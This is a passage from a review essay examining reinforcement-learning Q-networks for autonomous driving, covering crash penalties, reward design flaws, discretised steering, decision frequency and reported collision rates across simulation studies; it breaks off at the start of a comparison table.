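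A heavy penalty can also teach the car not to drive. Early in training almost every attempt to move ends in a crash, so staying still may score best. *DriveMind* (2025) tested several earlier reward designs with actor-critic methods. Cars trained with only a collision penalty barely moved, and those trained with large safety penalties were often over-cautious. A third design, which rewarded speed and overtaking, led to more collisions.

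However, caution does not always come from the penalty. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first rewarded the car for every second it was moving, regardless of speed. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too conservatively, because faster driving earned nothing extra. The paper then added a reward for high speed.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty could leave an untrained car stuck, and propose two ways around this. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the penalty can start small and grow to its full size as the car improves. The second method, which they describe but do not test, counts as safe shaping because the crash penalty is no longer reduced by the end of training.

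### Penalties that depend on the crash

A single fixed collision penalty is the same for a parking bump as for a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) criticise this in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They suggest impact speed as a practical substitute for collision damage, which a simulator can report but a real car can hardly measure. The crowd-driving reward that Knox and colleagues found to be the strictest uses speed this way, with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second.

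*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) uses a milder collision penalty, C × (1 + 0.1v), so the penalty for a crash at 30 m/s is four times that for one at standstill. Each car gets a random value of C between 0 and 1, which the network receives as an input. The simulated traffic therefore includes both careful and reckless drivers, and some cars receive almost no penalty for a collision.

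Other designs vary the penalty with who or what is hit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and awards 25 for arriving. The higher penalty for pedestrians and cyclists is sensible, but both penalties are still small compared with the reward for arriving. If only these end-of-drive rewards counted, setting off would score better on average than staying put as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian was below 25/40, or 62.5%.

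Scaling the penalty by severity therefore ranks crashes against each other but doesn't establish how large any crash penalty should be relative to the reward for progress. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds, and any collision replaces the whole block's reward with −5, so speed gained just before the impact can't offset the penalty. In Li and colleagues' formula, the step with the crash still earns its speed reward.

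### Taking safety out of the sum

Most of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed use a reward that is a weighted or unweighted sum of terms. Any such sum determines how much progress offsets a collision, even if nobody chose that amount deliberately. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

One alternative is to rank the goals. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a DQN with four goals in strict order of priority, including safety and comfort, each with its own threshold. Gains on a lower goal cannot make up for failing a higher one, but the designers still have to set the thresholds by hand. Another alternative is to set a separate limit on expected collisions. The designer then has to choose an acceptable crash rate instead of a penalty, but people can at least compare that rate with human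 driving.

Knox and colleagues also suggest stating every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving one second justifies about a one-in-two-billion risk of death. This can't be compared directly with the 6% above because most collisions are not fatal, but it illustrates the size of risk a designer might accept if they chose it deliberately.

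### Rewards as training aids

These criticisms assume that a reward should reflect what people want from a car. One can also treat it as a training tool, in which case a strange reward does no harm as long as the trained car drives well. The developers of highway-env take roughly this view. They keep the reward simple and expect good habits to emerge from it. For example, a car should learn to leave a safe gap because the vehicle ahead might brake, even if it isn't rewarded for the gap itself.

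Jaeger and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. Their reward gives up to 100 points for the percentage of the route completed, with fewer points during lesser violations such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts just 1 point. They deliberately kept that penalty small so that the car would not be penalised for starting to drive. A crash halfway along the route therefore earns about 49 points, while staying parked earns none. Knox and colleagues objected to this same ranking.

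Yet the resulting policy drove much better than earlier ones. On a CARLA benchmark whose driving score combines route completion with deductions for violations, it scored 64, against 22 for the standard version of the older method whose cars waited at green lights. It also collided with far fewer vehicles and pedestrians. Much of the gain came from using 30 times as much training data. When each reward was used with 10 million samples, the policy trained on the new reward scored 38 and the one trained on the old reward scored 34, each at its better batch size (the number of samples per update).

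The old reward worked better with the smaller batch size, and the new reward with the larger one. The new reward scored only 21 at the smaller size, while the old reward's score fell to 2 at the larger size because the cars did not move on many routes. A reward that helps training in one setup may therefore fail in another. Jaeger and colleagues used PPO and warn that their sparse reward may be harder to learn from with Q-learning methods. They did not test this, so their success with PPO does not show that the reward would work with a D3QN.

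The defence also requires researchers to measure behaviour separately from reward and to work out why a car crashes. Knox and colleagues report that most of the eight papers with reward shaping they studied in detail did not compare policies by total reward. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a network that had correctly learned a flawed reward.

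Li and colleagues' car failed to complete about three in ten drives in its first test. A crash risk of about 1.2% per second would be enough to explain that, and their reward function makes driving at top speed worthwhile even at a higher risk. More training might make the car safer, or it might only make it better at earning reward by risking crashes to go faster.

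## How well do these networks steer?

A Q-network can choose only from the list of actions its designers give it, whatever the reward. In simulation, such lists have been fine enough to keep a car in its lane and to change lanes among a few other vehicles. Slow robots have also used them to steer around obstacles. But none of the four main steering studies tests a swerve around an obstacle at road speed.

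### Steering in steps

A DQN needs a separate output for each steering angle, so designers select a few angles from the continuous range. In *End-to-End Autonomous Driving Through Dueling Double Deep Q-Network*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2021) used 17 angles: straight ahead and eight on each side, from about 0.1 to 5 degrees. They spaced the angles more closely near zero so that the car would drive smoothly on straight roads.

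These networks choose from a fixed list of steering angles, so if a bend needs an angle between two of them, the car has to alternate. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained a value-based network to drive through CARLA's towns using one front camera. With five steering values, the car oscillated and left its lane. Nine or 27 values worked better. An early version of the reward added to the problem, because a car that weaved around the lane centre received almost as much reward as one that drove straight. Toromanoff and colleagues then added a reward term for pointing along the road.

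A longer list of steering angles still allows sudden jumps, since a DQN can choose the leftmost angle immediately after the rightmost one. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) tested a DQN and an actor-critic method with continuous actions in TORCS. Both kept the car in its lane, but the DQN steered more abruptly.

The number of outputs grows much faster when the network also controls speed, because each combination of steering and speed needs its own output. Toromanoff and colleagues used four throttle and brake settings, so nine steering values gave 36 combinations and 27 gave 108. *An Advantage-based Optimization Method for Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Space* (2024) calculates a total of 625 for two controls with 25 values each.

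This slows learning, because each step of driving directly trains only one output. If the car tried all 625 combinations equally often, it would try each one once every 625 steps on average, and steps where that combination mattered would be even rarer.

### Separate output branches

Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed giving each control its own set of outputs. Their network has shared early layers and a single estimate V of the state's value, followed by one branch of advantages for each control. For control *d*, the Q-value is

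Q_d(s, a_d) = V(s) + A_d(s, a_d) − mean of A_d over that control's options

This applies the dueling formula to each branch separately. The car uses the highest-valued angle from the steering branch and the highest-valued setting from the speed branch. Two controls with 25 values each need 50 advantage outputs instead of 625. Training uses the double DQN target, averaged over the branches.

The drawback is that neither branch takes account of what the other is about to choose. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the four combinations have these true values:

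| | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 10 | −50 (skid) |
| Keep speed | −100 (crash) | 10 |

If the car has tried all four combinations equally often, each branch learns only averages. Braking averages −20 and keeping speed −45, while swerving averages −20 and going straight −45. The branches therefore choose to brake and swerve, and the car skids. An ordinary Q-network with four outputs would choose one of the two good combinations. More training can fix this, because once the car brakes nearly every time, the steering branch learns that going straight is better. Tavakoli and colleagues also found that the shared layers help with coordination, since entirely separate networks for each control performed much worse as the number of controls increased.

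The experiments used simulated robot arms and walking robots, and the benefit of branching depended on the number of controls. On an arm with two controls and 17 values for each, an ordinary dueling double DQN handled all 289 combinations very well. On a hopping robot with three controls, and so 4,913 combinations, it was ineffective, while the branching network still learned. A car with one steering command and one speed command is closer to the arm, so it may not need branches unless the commands are divided into very fine steps. On the simpler tasks, the continuous method DDPG did as well as the branching network or better.

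*Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) models the Q-value as a quadratic function of the action, so a formula gives the best action directly, without a list of actions to choose from. Because the function has a single peak, it can't represent two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

### Hybrid actions

Some driving choices really are discrete, such as which lane to use, while acceleration is continuous. A parametrised Q-network handles both. Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, gave theirs three options: left, stay and right. At each step it works as follows:

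1. An actor network proposes a sideways and a forward acceleration for each of the three options.
2. A Q-network scores each option together with its proposed accelerations.
3. The car applies the accelerations that belong to the highest-scoring option.

The Q-network learns from rewards as usual, and the actor learns to propose accelerations that raise the Q-values. The paper's training target takes a plain maximum, so the method does not use double learning. It does not use a dueling network either.

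Fang and colleagues divide the work between two learners instead. A D3QN chooses the lane every 2 seconds, and TD3, an actor-critic method related to DDPG, takes that choice as an input and sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. They tested this in SUMO on a 420-metre stretch of a three-lane motorway and compared it with a D3QN that chose both lane and acceleration from fixed lists. They also tested a conventional pair of rules, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates acceleration from speed and the gap ahead, and MOBIL, which changes lanes if the gain is large enough and the gap is safe.

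| System | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| D3QN with fixed lists for both | 115 km/h | 2.1% |
| D3QN and TD3 | 153 km/h | 3.4% |
| D3QN and TD3 with added predictions | 159 km/h | 0.1% |
| IDM and MOBIL | 147 km/h | 0% |

The added predictions estimate where the vehicles ahead will be over the next 2 seconds and how likely a human driver or MOBIL would be to change lanes. Without them, the hybrid system was much faster than the all-discrete one but crashed more often, so continuous acceleration does not explain the full system's low collision rate.

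Under the conventional rules, the vehicle had no collisions and was only 8% slower than under the full system. The rules had an advantage, though, because the surrounding traffic in the simulation followed the same two models.

### How often the car decides

Suppose a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) finds an obstacle in its lane. Moving 2 metres sideways at a constant 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 22 metres. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 39 metres. If the obstacle appears just after a decision, the car must also cover the full distance to the next decision before it can react:

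| Time between decisions | Distance between decisions | Distance needed to swerve | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 25 m | 42 m |
| 0.2 s | 5 m | 27 m | 44 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 47 m | 64 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 72 m | 89 m |

With one decision per second, the wait for the next decision can be longer than the swerve. A real car would need more distance, because the example ignores delays in the sensors, steering and tyres. The car in the example is also still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s when it clears the obstacle. To finish the 2-metre shift with no sideways speed, it would have to steer one way and then the other, which would take 1.3 seconds and 32 metres.

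A network that sets the steering directly once a second could not do this, because it would hold the first command for the full second, by which time the car would be 2.5 metres to the side and moving sideways at 5 m/s. Networks that decide this slowly, such as the highway D3QN of Li and colleagues, therefore choose manoeuvres and leave the steering to a conventional controller. If a hazard appears between decisions, the car still cannot respond until the next decision unless the controller can react on its own.

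However, deciding more often makes learning harder. A steering choice that lasts a tenth of a second barely affects the future, because the next choice can undo it. The options therefore have similar Q-values, and small errors in those values are more likely to change which option the car picks. The discount factor, γ, also applies at every step. At γ = 0.9, a crash 4 seconds away counts for 66% of its penalty if the car decides once a second, but only 1.5% if it decides ten times a second. Designers who shorten the step have to raise γ to give a future crash the same weight.

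Fang and colleagues tested this trade-off for lane choices. When the D3QN chose a lane every 0.1 seconds instead of every 2 seconds, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 0.9%. If they used 1,000 drives, as they did in a separate emergency-braking test, the number of collisions rose from one to nine. Choosing lanes less often was workable because TD3 could still brake ten times a second. At the full system's average speed, a car that chooses a lane every 2 seconds travels nearly 90 metres between choices and makes only about five per drive.

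### What the four studies tested

The remaining two steering studies used small wheeled robots. Wu, Esfahani and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Steer through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined double learning with a branching dueling network. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a D3QN to avoid obstacles with a single ordinary camera. The four studies differ in almost everything that affects how hard steering is:

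| | Peng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 80 km/h, slower in bends | Up to 2.5 km/h | Up to 1.4 km/h | 18 km/h at the start |
| Input | Camera image and seven speed readings | Four depth images | Depth estimated from a colour image | 24 numbers describing nearby vehicles and the road |
| Actions | 17 steering angles | Seven speeds and seven turn rates | Two speeds and five turn rates | Three lane options with continuous acceleration |
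| Test | 15 simulated laps | 50 episodes in each of three simulated worlds | Real runs of 20 seconds and longer | 100 episodes in each of four simulated scenarios |
| Measure of success | High reward and small distance from the lane centre | No collision before the step limit | Avoiding obstacles, with no success rate | No collision with a vehicle or the road edge |
| Other traffic | None mentioned | No vehicles; pedestrians in real-world demonstrations | No vehicles; some moving obstacles | Two to four vehicles |
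| Conventional baseline | None | None | None | IDM and MOBIL |

Some studies do not measure steering performance in any of these ways. Issa, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Double Deep Q-Learning and Faster R-CNN-Based Autonomous Vehicle Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance*, trained a double DQN with five actions in the video game GTA V. They judged it better than plain DQN because it changed lanes less often and had higher average Q-values. But a car can change lanes rarely and still drive badly, and higher Q-values are weak evidence of improvement because double learning is meant to reduce inflated Q-values. They report no collision rate for any method.

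### Lane keeping in TORCS

Peng and colleagues state in their abstract that their D3QN surpasses human drivers. The network received a 64 × 64 greyscale image, the car's forward and sideways speeds, the engine speed and the speed of each wheel. It controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller handled the throttle and brake. Over 15 laps, its average distance from the lane centre was about a fifth of the human driver's.

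This comparison shows only that the network beat one person at the task it had trained for. That person steered with a keyboard after 30 minutes of practice, and keys are either pressed or released, which makes it hard to hold a small, steady angle. The scoring also favoured the network, because its training reward penalised every departure from the lane centre, while a person driving round a racetrack has little reason to follow the centre so closely.

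Peng and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same track. During the test, they kept the 10% of random actions used for exploration, and the car recovered from the errors these caused. They reasonably take this as evidence that the network had not simply memorised a fixed sequence of movements, but the test does not show how the car would handle a different track.

The most informative baseline would have been a conventional steering controller, since following a known line is a standard control problem and the study already used a conventional controller for speed. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the D3QN steered unusually well or the task was easy.

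Peng and colleagues planned to move to continuous actions for smoother control, as other researchers have done. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025) trained DDPG to steer in CARLA in steps of 0.05 seconds, using examples from conventional controllers. One version outputs how fast the steering should change instead of the angle itself. On a scale from −1 to 1, it can change the steering by at most about 0.08 per step, whereas Peng and colleagues' network can jump by 0.5. The smoother system also had an easy task, which was to follow the centre of a lane with no disturbances and no errors in detecting the road.

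### Robots at walking pace

Wu and colleagues tested a branching network in three simulated worlds, from the simplest to an office building. It succeeded in 100%, 88% and 62% of episodes, while the best of four other Q-networks reached 92%, 46% and 42%. Each network ran 50 episodes per world. The branching network's lead in the second world is too large to be chance, but its lead in the office, 31 successes to 21, is much less certain to be a real difference.

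Branching may not be the reason for these leads. The branching network set both a speed and a turn rate at each step, while the other networks could set only one of them. A robot that must choose between slowing down and turning is at a disadvantage in a narrow doorway, whatever its network's architecture. Testing an ordinary Q-network with all 49 combinations of speed and turn rate would have separated the effect of branching from the effect of setting both at once, and Tavakoli and colleagues' results suggest that such a network can learn with that many actions.

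This study counted an episode as a success if the robot avoided collisions for 500 steps in the simplest world or 200 in the others, whether or not it went anywhere. At its lowest speed and highest turn rate, the robot would drive in a circle with a radius of 13 centimetres, so it could have succeeded by circling wherever it had room to turn. The success rate alone would not show whether it did. It probably did not, since the reward favours fast, straight driving and the branching network's reward in the second world was about twice that of the next-best network.

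Xie and colleagues tested their D3QN on a real robot for 20 seconds each in a doorway, a corridor and an office, and for longer in a cluttered room. At its top speed of 0.4 m/s, the robot could travel at most 8 metres in each 20-second run. It avoided the obstacles in the runs they describe, although its steering was somewhat unstable near a printer. In the cluttered room it tended to repeat the same loop, which they attribute to a reward that favours gentle curves. They compared the D3QN's training speed only with that of DQN and double DQN, so the study does not show whether a conventional path planner would have done better.

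Both studies show that a Q-network can turn images into sensible steering commands, but they provide little evidence about cars because the robots moved so slowly. Xie and colleagues' robot chose an action every 0.2 seconds and moved at most 8 centimetres between choices. A car at 25 m/s travels 5 metres in that time and, unlike the robot, can't turn nearly on the spot if it gets too close to something.

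### Lane changes with a parametrised Q-network

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study is the only one of the four with other road traffic and a conventional baseline. In each scenario, the car starts behind a slow vehicle and beside another in the next lane. MOBIL does not allow a lane change in that position. The trained car accelerates past the vehicle beside it and then moves into the gap ahead of it, which requires coordinating speed and steering. Some scenarios add a second lane change or leading vehicles with varying speeds.

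The car had no collisions in 400 test episodes. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with IDM and MOBIL on mean squared acceleration, where a lower value means a more comfortable ride, and on inverse time to collision, which is high when a crash is close.

| | IDM and MOBIL | Parametrised Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared acceleration | 1.6 to 3.7 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Highest inverse time to collision | 0.214 per second | 0.054 to 0.107 per second |
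| Equivalent time to collision | 4.7 s | 9 to 19 s |

These are clear improvements, but the scenarios were narrow. The paper lists only one starting position and speed for each vehicle. Unless the tests varied these, 100 episodes of a scenario contain far fewer than 100 different situations. The baseline's highest inverse time to collision is identical in all four scenarios, which suggests that the same opening encounter produced it each time. Training also appears to have been separate for each scenario, so the car was tested on the same traffic pattern it was trained on.

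The network also receives the ideal lane as an input. A formula marks the next lane as ideal if the leading vehicle there is faster, so the network mainly had to learn when and how to reach the ideal lane.

Its steering was also very gentle, with sideways acceleration limited to 0.3 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² in the swerve example. At 0.3 m/s², a 2-metre shift to the side takes at least 3.7 seconds, and a full lane change that ends with no sideways speed takes about 7 seconds. At its starting speed of 5 m/s, the car would travel 18 metres during the 2-metre shift, but it could stop in about 4 metres with its braking limit of 3 m/s². It would therefore have to rely on its brakes if an obstacle appeared suddenly.

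## How well do they avoid other road users?

Published collision rates for Q-networks range from zero to more than 50% of test drives. Most of these networks choose only a lane or a speed, and a conventional controller does any steering. The tests therefore measure whether the car picks safe gaps and brakes in time, rather than how well it steers.

### Highway overtaking and lane changes

In 2020, two teams with some members in common tested dueling networks on a simulated three-lane highway. In *Decision-making Strategy on Highway for Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network for 2,000 episodes to drive one vehicle, the ego vehicle, past 30 slower vehicles ahead of it. The IDM and MOBIL models controlled the other vehicles. Once a second, the network chose to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. Liao and colleagues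 call the method "DDQN", the usual abbreviation for double DQN, but their formulas describe a dueling network with the ordinary DQN target.

The final test had 10 episodes. In at least one, the car changed lanes with too little room and hit another vehicle. Liao and colleagues call this situation infrequent, but 10 episodes are too few to show how often it happens.

Collisions reportedly stopped after about 1,300 of the 2,000 training episodes with the dueling network, 1,700 with plain DQN and 1,950 with IDM and MOBIL. The last figure is puzzling because IDM and MOBIL do not learn. Chance or some change in the simulated traffic may have stopped their collisions, and may also explain part of the networks' apparent progress.

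Liu, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Dueling Deep Q Network for Highway Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a very similar highway and the same number of training episodes. They published training curves but no separate test. They reported that the car reached the end of the road in most of the last 1,000 episodes, but did not give the number of failures.

The reward formulas printed in both papers can give the highest score to an early crash. Highway-env avoids this flaw by not allowing negative rewards. At every step, the car loses points in proportion to the square of the difference between its speed and its maximum of 40 m/s. With the discount factor of 0.8 that both studies used, crashing at once loses fewer points than driving on at any steady speed below about 38 m/s. Liu and colleagues report scores of up to 20, but the printed reward is never above zero, so their code must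 have differed from the printed formula.

Two thousand episodes may also be too few. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) trained a plain DQN for either 20,000 or 50,000 steps. With the longer training, the success rate rose from 63% to 89% on its main highway task and from 62% to 73% on a merging task. On the highway, the shorter training led to more than three times as many failures. Some of the added safety came from the longer-trained car changing lanes half as often and driving more slowly. These results come from a single seed, so the gap might differ with another. Some recent studies train for far longer. *SARAD* (2026) ran its DQN baseline for 160,000 highway episodes, 80 times as many as the 2020 studies.

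The highest collision rates come from tests in CARLA. In *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making*, Gao, Qu and Chen (2025) put the car among 100 vehicles driven at 24 km/h by CARLA's autopilot. They gave it a target speed of 30 km/h, so it had to keep overtaking. The network chose only whether to move left, move right or stay in lane.

| Method | Inputs | Collision rate |
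|---|---|---|
| DQN | Not stated | 53.3% |
| A2C, an actor-critic method | Not stated | 52.2% |
| PPO | Positions, speeds and similar data | 50.0% |
| PPO | The same data and an overhead image | 34.0% |
| PPO | The same data and predicted paths of nearby vehicles | 22.7% |
| PPO | All of these | 10.5% |

PPO's extra inputs account for most of the large safety gap between DQN in the first row and PPO in the last. With only basic data, PPO did almost as badly as DQN. If the DQN also received only basic data, giving it the richer inputs might have made it do about as well as PPO, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

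A real car could not easily obtain some of those inputs, because the image shows the traffic from above and the simulator supplies the correct label for every pixel.

The task may also have been impossible at times. The paper describes no rule for slowing down behind another vehicle. If the controller always held 30 km/h, the car would hit the vehicle ahead whenever the neighbouring lanes were full, whatever the network chose. The figures are slightly unreliable, because the paper doesn't give the number of test episodes, and the shares of successes, collisions and timeouts add up to 98% in one row and 101% in another.

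Fang and colleagues report far lower rates for their hybrid of D3QN and TD3. They trained it for 1,000 episodes, in traffic whose IDM and MOBIL settings they had fitted to drone recordings of German motorways. They then tested it in two harder scenarios. One had about 50% more traffic. In the other, a vehicle 100 to 300 metres ahead in the same lane braked hard, stood still for 3 seconds and gradually drove off again. Two earlier hybrid designs went through the same tests:

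| System | Ordinary traffic | Dense traffic | Sudden braking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN and TD3 with added predictions | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Double DQN and TD3 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| D3QN and DDPG | 2.7% | 1.8% | 24.1% |

The two earlier designs crashed in fewer than 3% of ordinary drives but in about a quarter of those where another vehicle braked suddenly, so their collision rate in ordinary traffic was a poor guide to their rate in emergencies. The full system averaged 154 km/h in the sudden-braking test. At that speed, it would need about 183 metres to stop at its braking limit of 5 m/s², so it may have had to change lanes as well as brake if the braking vehicle was close.

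The added predictions plausibly explain the difference, but Fang and colleagues tested the system without them only in ordinary traffic. The earlier designs were also at a disadvantage because they kept the settings from their original publications. The conventional rules had no collisions in ordinary traffic but were not included in either of the harder tests, so the study does not show whether the learned system would beat them in an emergency, where the comparison would matter most.

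### Junctions

At a junction, the main decision is when to go. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a DQN and a double DQN to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. Fifteen other vehicles started at random positions and speeds. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) set their acceleration, and they braked for vehicles with priority, but the ego vehicle had the lowest priority. The network chose once a second whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, while a conventional controller steered.

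After 4,000 training episodes, each network was tested in 40 drives. The reported collision rates were 15% for DQN and 6.25% for double DQN. A rate of 15% is six crashes in 40 drives, but 6.25% is two and a half, so either that rate or the number of drives must be wrong. If double DQN actually crashed two or three times, the difference of three or four crashes could easily be due to chance.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also conclude that the learned method is better than IDM, but they give no collision rate for an ego vehicle controlled by IDM. They base the claim on one drive in which two other vehicles hit each other and the ego vehicle stopped in time.

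In a later and much larger junction test, Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, had a car drive straight across a junction without traffic lights while four other vehicles crossed it at constant speed. The test used four layouts, ranging from the easiest, where one vehicle's path crossed the car's, to the hardest, where all four did. Every quarter of a second, the car chose one of nine accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s², but it did not steer.

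The comparison covered four methods. Two of them, the DQN and D-DDPG, learned only from driving, without a model of how traffic moves. D-DDPG is a version of the actor-critic method DDPG that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Fitted value iteration (FVI) learns a value for each state and uses a traffic model to predict where each of the nine actions would lead. Rollout classification policy iteration (RCPI) uses the model more heavily, simulating the rest of the drive for each possible action, with the current policy making the later choices. It then trains a network to pick the action that scored best.

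Xie and Liu trained each method with five seeds and 2.5 million network updates per seed. The DQN took one driving step per update, which comes to about 174 hours of simulated driving. For each seed, they kept the version with the highest average reward on 500 validation drives and tested it from 4,000 other starting situations, making 20,000 test drives per method.

| Method | 1 conflicting vehicle | 2 | 3 | 4 | Crashes in 20,000 drives |
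|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 1 |
| FVI | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 0.38% | 20 |
| D-DDPG | 0% | 0% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 26 |
| DQN | 0% | 0.16% | 0.36% | 1.06% | 79 |

All 79 of the DQN's crashes were avoidable. Xie and Liu also ran an optimiser that planned the whole sequence of accelerations with full knowledge of how the traffic would move, and it found a collision-free plan for every starting situation. Each plan took about six minutes to compute, whereas the DQN had to choose in a fraction of a millisecond. But the DQN had all the information it needed to predict the traffic, because its inputs included the exact position and velocity of every vehicle and the other vehicles never changed speed.

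The DQN's collisions are probably due to errors in learning rather than a bad reward, because the optimiser used the same reward and never crashed. The reward has no special penalty for a crash. At each step, it deducts points for deviating from 5 m/s (6 for standing still) and for being near another vehicle (about 25 at 2 metres and 385 at half a metre).

Xie and Liu attribute those errors to how each method computes its training targets. RCPI adds up the rewards along a complete simulated drive. Because nothing in this simulation is random, the sum is the exact value of an action under the current policy. The other three methods use a network to predict the rewards after the next step. Any error in that prediction enters the target the network learns from, and the updated network then helps compute later targets, so errors can accumulate over training.

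This explanation is consistent with RCPI's better results, but RCPI also used far more data. It computed its targets from 38 billion simulated steps, compared with 160 million for the DQN, counting a step each time it was used.

It does not explain why the DQN crashed three to four times as often as FVI and D-DDPG, which also rely on predicted values. The DQN may have done worse than FVI because each DQN sample corrects the value of only one action, while FVI checks all nine actions in every state it trains on. Overestimation, which double learning is meant to reduce, may also have contributed, but Xie and Liu tested neither double nor dueling networks. A D3QN might have done better than their plain DQN.

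Average reward was a poor guide to safety here. The DQN earned a higher average reward than FVI but had four times as many crashes, because a few bad drives hardly change an average over thousands. Xie and Liu selected the final version of each network by average reward, so they may have passed over versions that crashed less. The DQN's performance fell much less after its peak than that of D-DDPG, the other method without a traffic model. Xie and Liu recommend the DQN where no model is available and stable training matters, but with a separate collision check because none of the four methods avoided every crash.

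The crash counts depend on a simplified simulation of a junction, which treats vehicles as points and records a collision only if two of them come within 0.5 metres of each other. If a car 5 metres long drove into the side of another that was 2 metres wide, their centres would be about 3.5 metres apart, so the simulation would record no collision. Two points might also pass through each other between time steps. If both travel at 5 m/s on crossing paths, their relative position changes by 1.8 metres per step, which is more than the width of the collision zone. The reward discourages these close passes, but the paper does not report how often they happened.

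Constant-speed traffic makes collisions harder to avoid because it never brakes to let the car through, as real drivers can. But it is also perfectly predictable, so the car never has to deal with a driver who hesitates and then sets off.

### Pedestrians and emergency braking

Pedestrians are less predictable, and the crosswalk study by Trumpp and colleagues varied how predictable they were. The car approached at 30 to 50 km/h and chose between six levels of braking and acceleration ten times a second. Its controller used double learning and a dueling network, and trained for 8,000 episodes with each of eight seeds. In the first setting, the pedestrian followed a fixed rule and started walking if the car was at least 3 seconds away, but otherwise waited until it had passed. Trumpp and colleagues then added random errors to what the pedestrian perceived.

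The median collision rate across the seeds was zero when errors were absent or small. This result is fairly easy to achieve, because a car 3 seconds away at 50 km/h is still 42 metres away, and the simulated car could stop in about 10 metres with its hardest braking. With the largest errors, typically around half of the true value, the collision rate was 0.135%. The car also drove more cautiously and took 23% longer to finish the drive.

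A second DQN controlled the pedestrian in another version of the test, so the car and the pedestrian learned at the same time. The median collision rate peaked at 0.125% with moderate perception errors and fell with larger ones. Trumpp and colleagues found that the pedestrian had learned to walk out recklessly and rely on the car to stop. This made the pedestrian easier to predict, and the car adapted.

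The study usefully compares the learned systems with a car that sets its speed by a fixed formula. Like them, this car avoided every collision when the pedestrian's errors were small, but it crashed more often than either of them at the two highest error levels. This is some of the better evidence that a Q-network can be safer than a simple rule. However, the test had only one pedestrian and no other traffic, and the paper does not give the number of test drives. The simulation treated the pedestrian as a point without width, although it counted anyone within half a metre of the car as hit. Training with a wider margin of 1.5 metres reduced collisions in the test.

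In the most recent braking study, *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026) trained a D3QN in CARLA to follow one vehicle at a safe distance. Its inputs were the car's speed, the car's current action, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and a signal for whether the driver was drowsy. The D3QN could brake at four strengths, coast or accelerate fully. A separate network detected drowsiness from heartbeat recordings, and whenever it did, the simulation delayed the car's actions by half a second.

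The abstract gives a success rate of 99.99%, but the results section describes one failure in 1,000 test drives of 30 seconds, which is a success rate of 99.9%. That failure rate is ten times the one implied by the abstract. The car was closer to the vehicle ahead than the study's safe distance for 0.9 seconds in total, all in drowsy conditions. Its average following distance was about 22.9 metres both with and without the delay, so the network had learned to compensate for slower responses. The car braked slightly harder on average when the driver was drowsy.

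These are good results for a narrow task. The only other vehicle followed fixed speed profiles, and nobody cut in or crossed the road. Hafidi and colleagues compared the D3QN with other Q-networks only on training reward and did not test a conventional emergency brake.

The simulation's treatment of drowsiness also makes the test easier than it sounds. In a separate check, the detector missed 10 of 79 drowsy periods. But the simulation delays the car only when the detector reports drowsiness, so the car always has information about the delay, and a missed period does no harm. The delay is also hard to justify, because an automatic brake does not have to wait for a drowsy driver.

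Hafidi and colleagues also cite two earlier results that depend heavily on the test conditions. A DQN by Chae and colleagues (2017) that brakes for pedestrians had no collisions when the time to collision was above 1.5 seconds. A double DQN for highway driving by Makantasis and colleagues had no collisions when rules restricted its actions, but crashed in 2% to 4% of cases without them.

### Why the rates differ so much

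The studies differ in almost every condition that could affect a collision rate:

| Study | Other road users | Training | Test drives | Baseline without learning | Q-network's collision rate |
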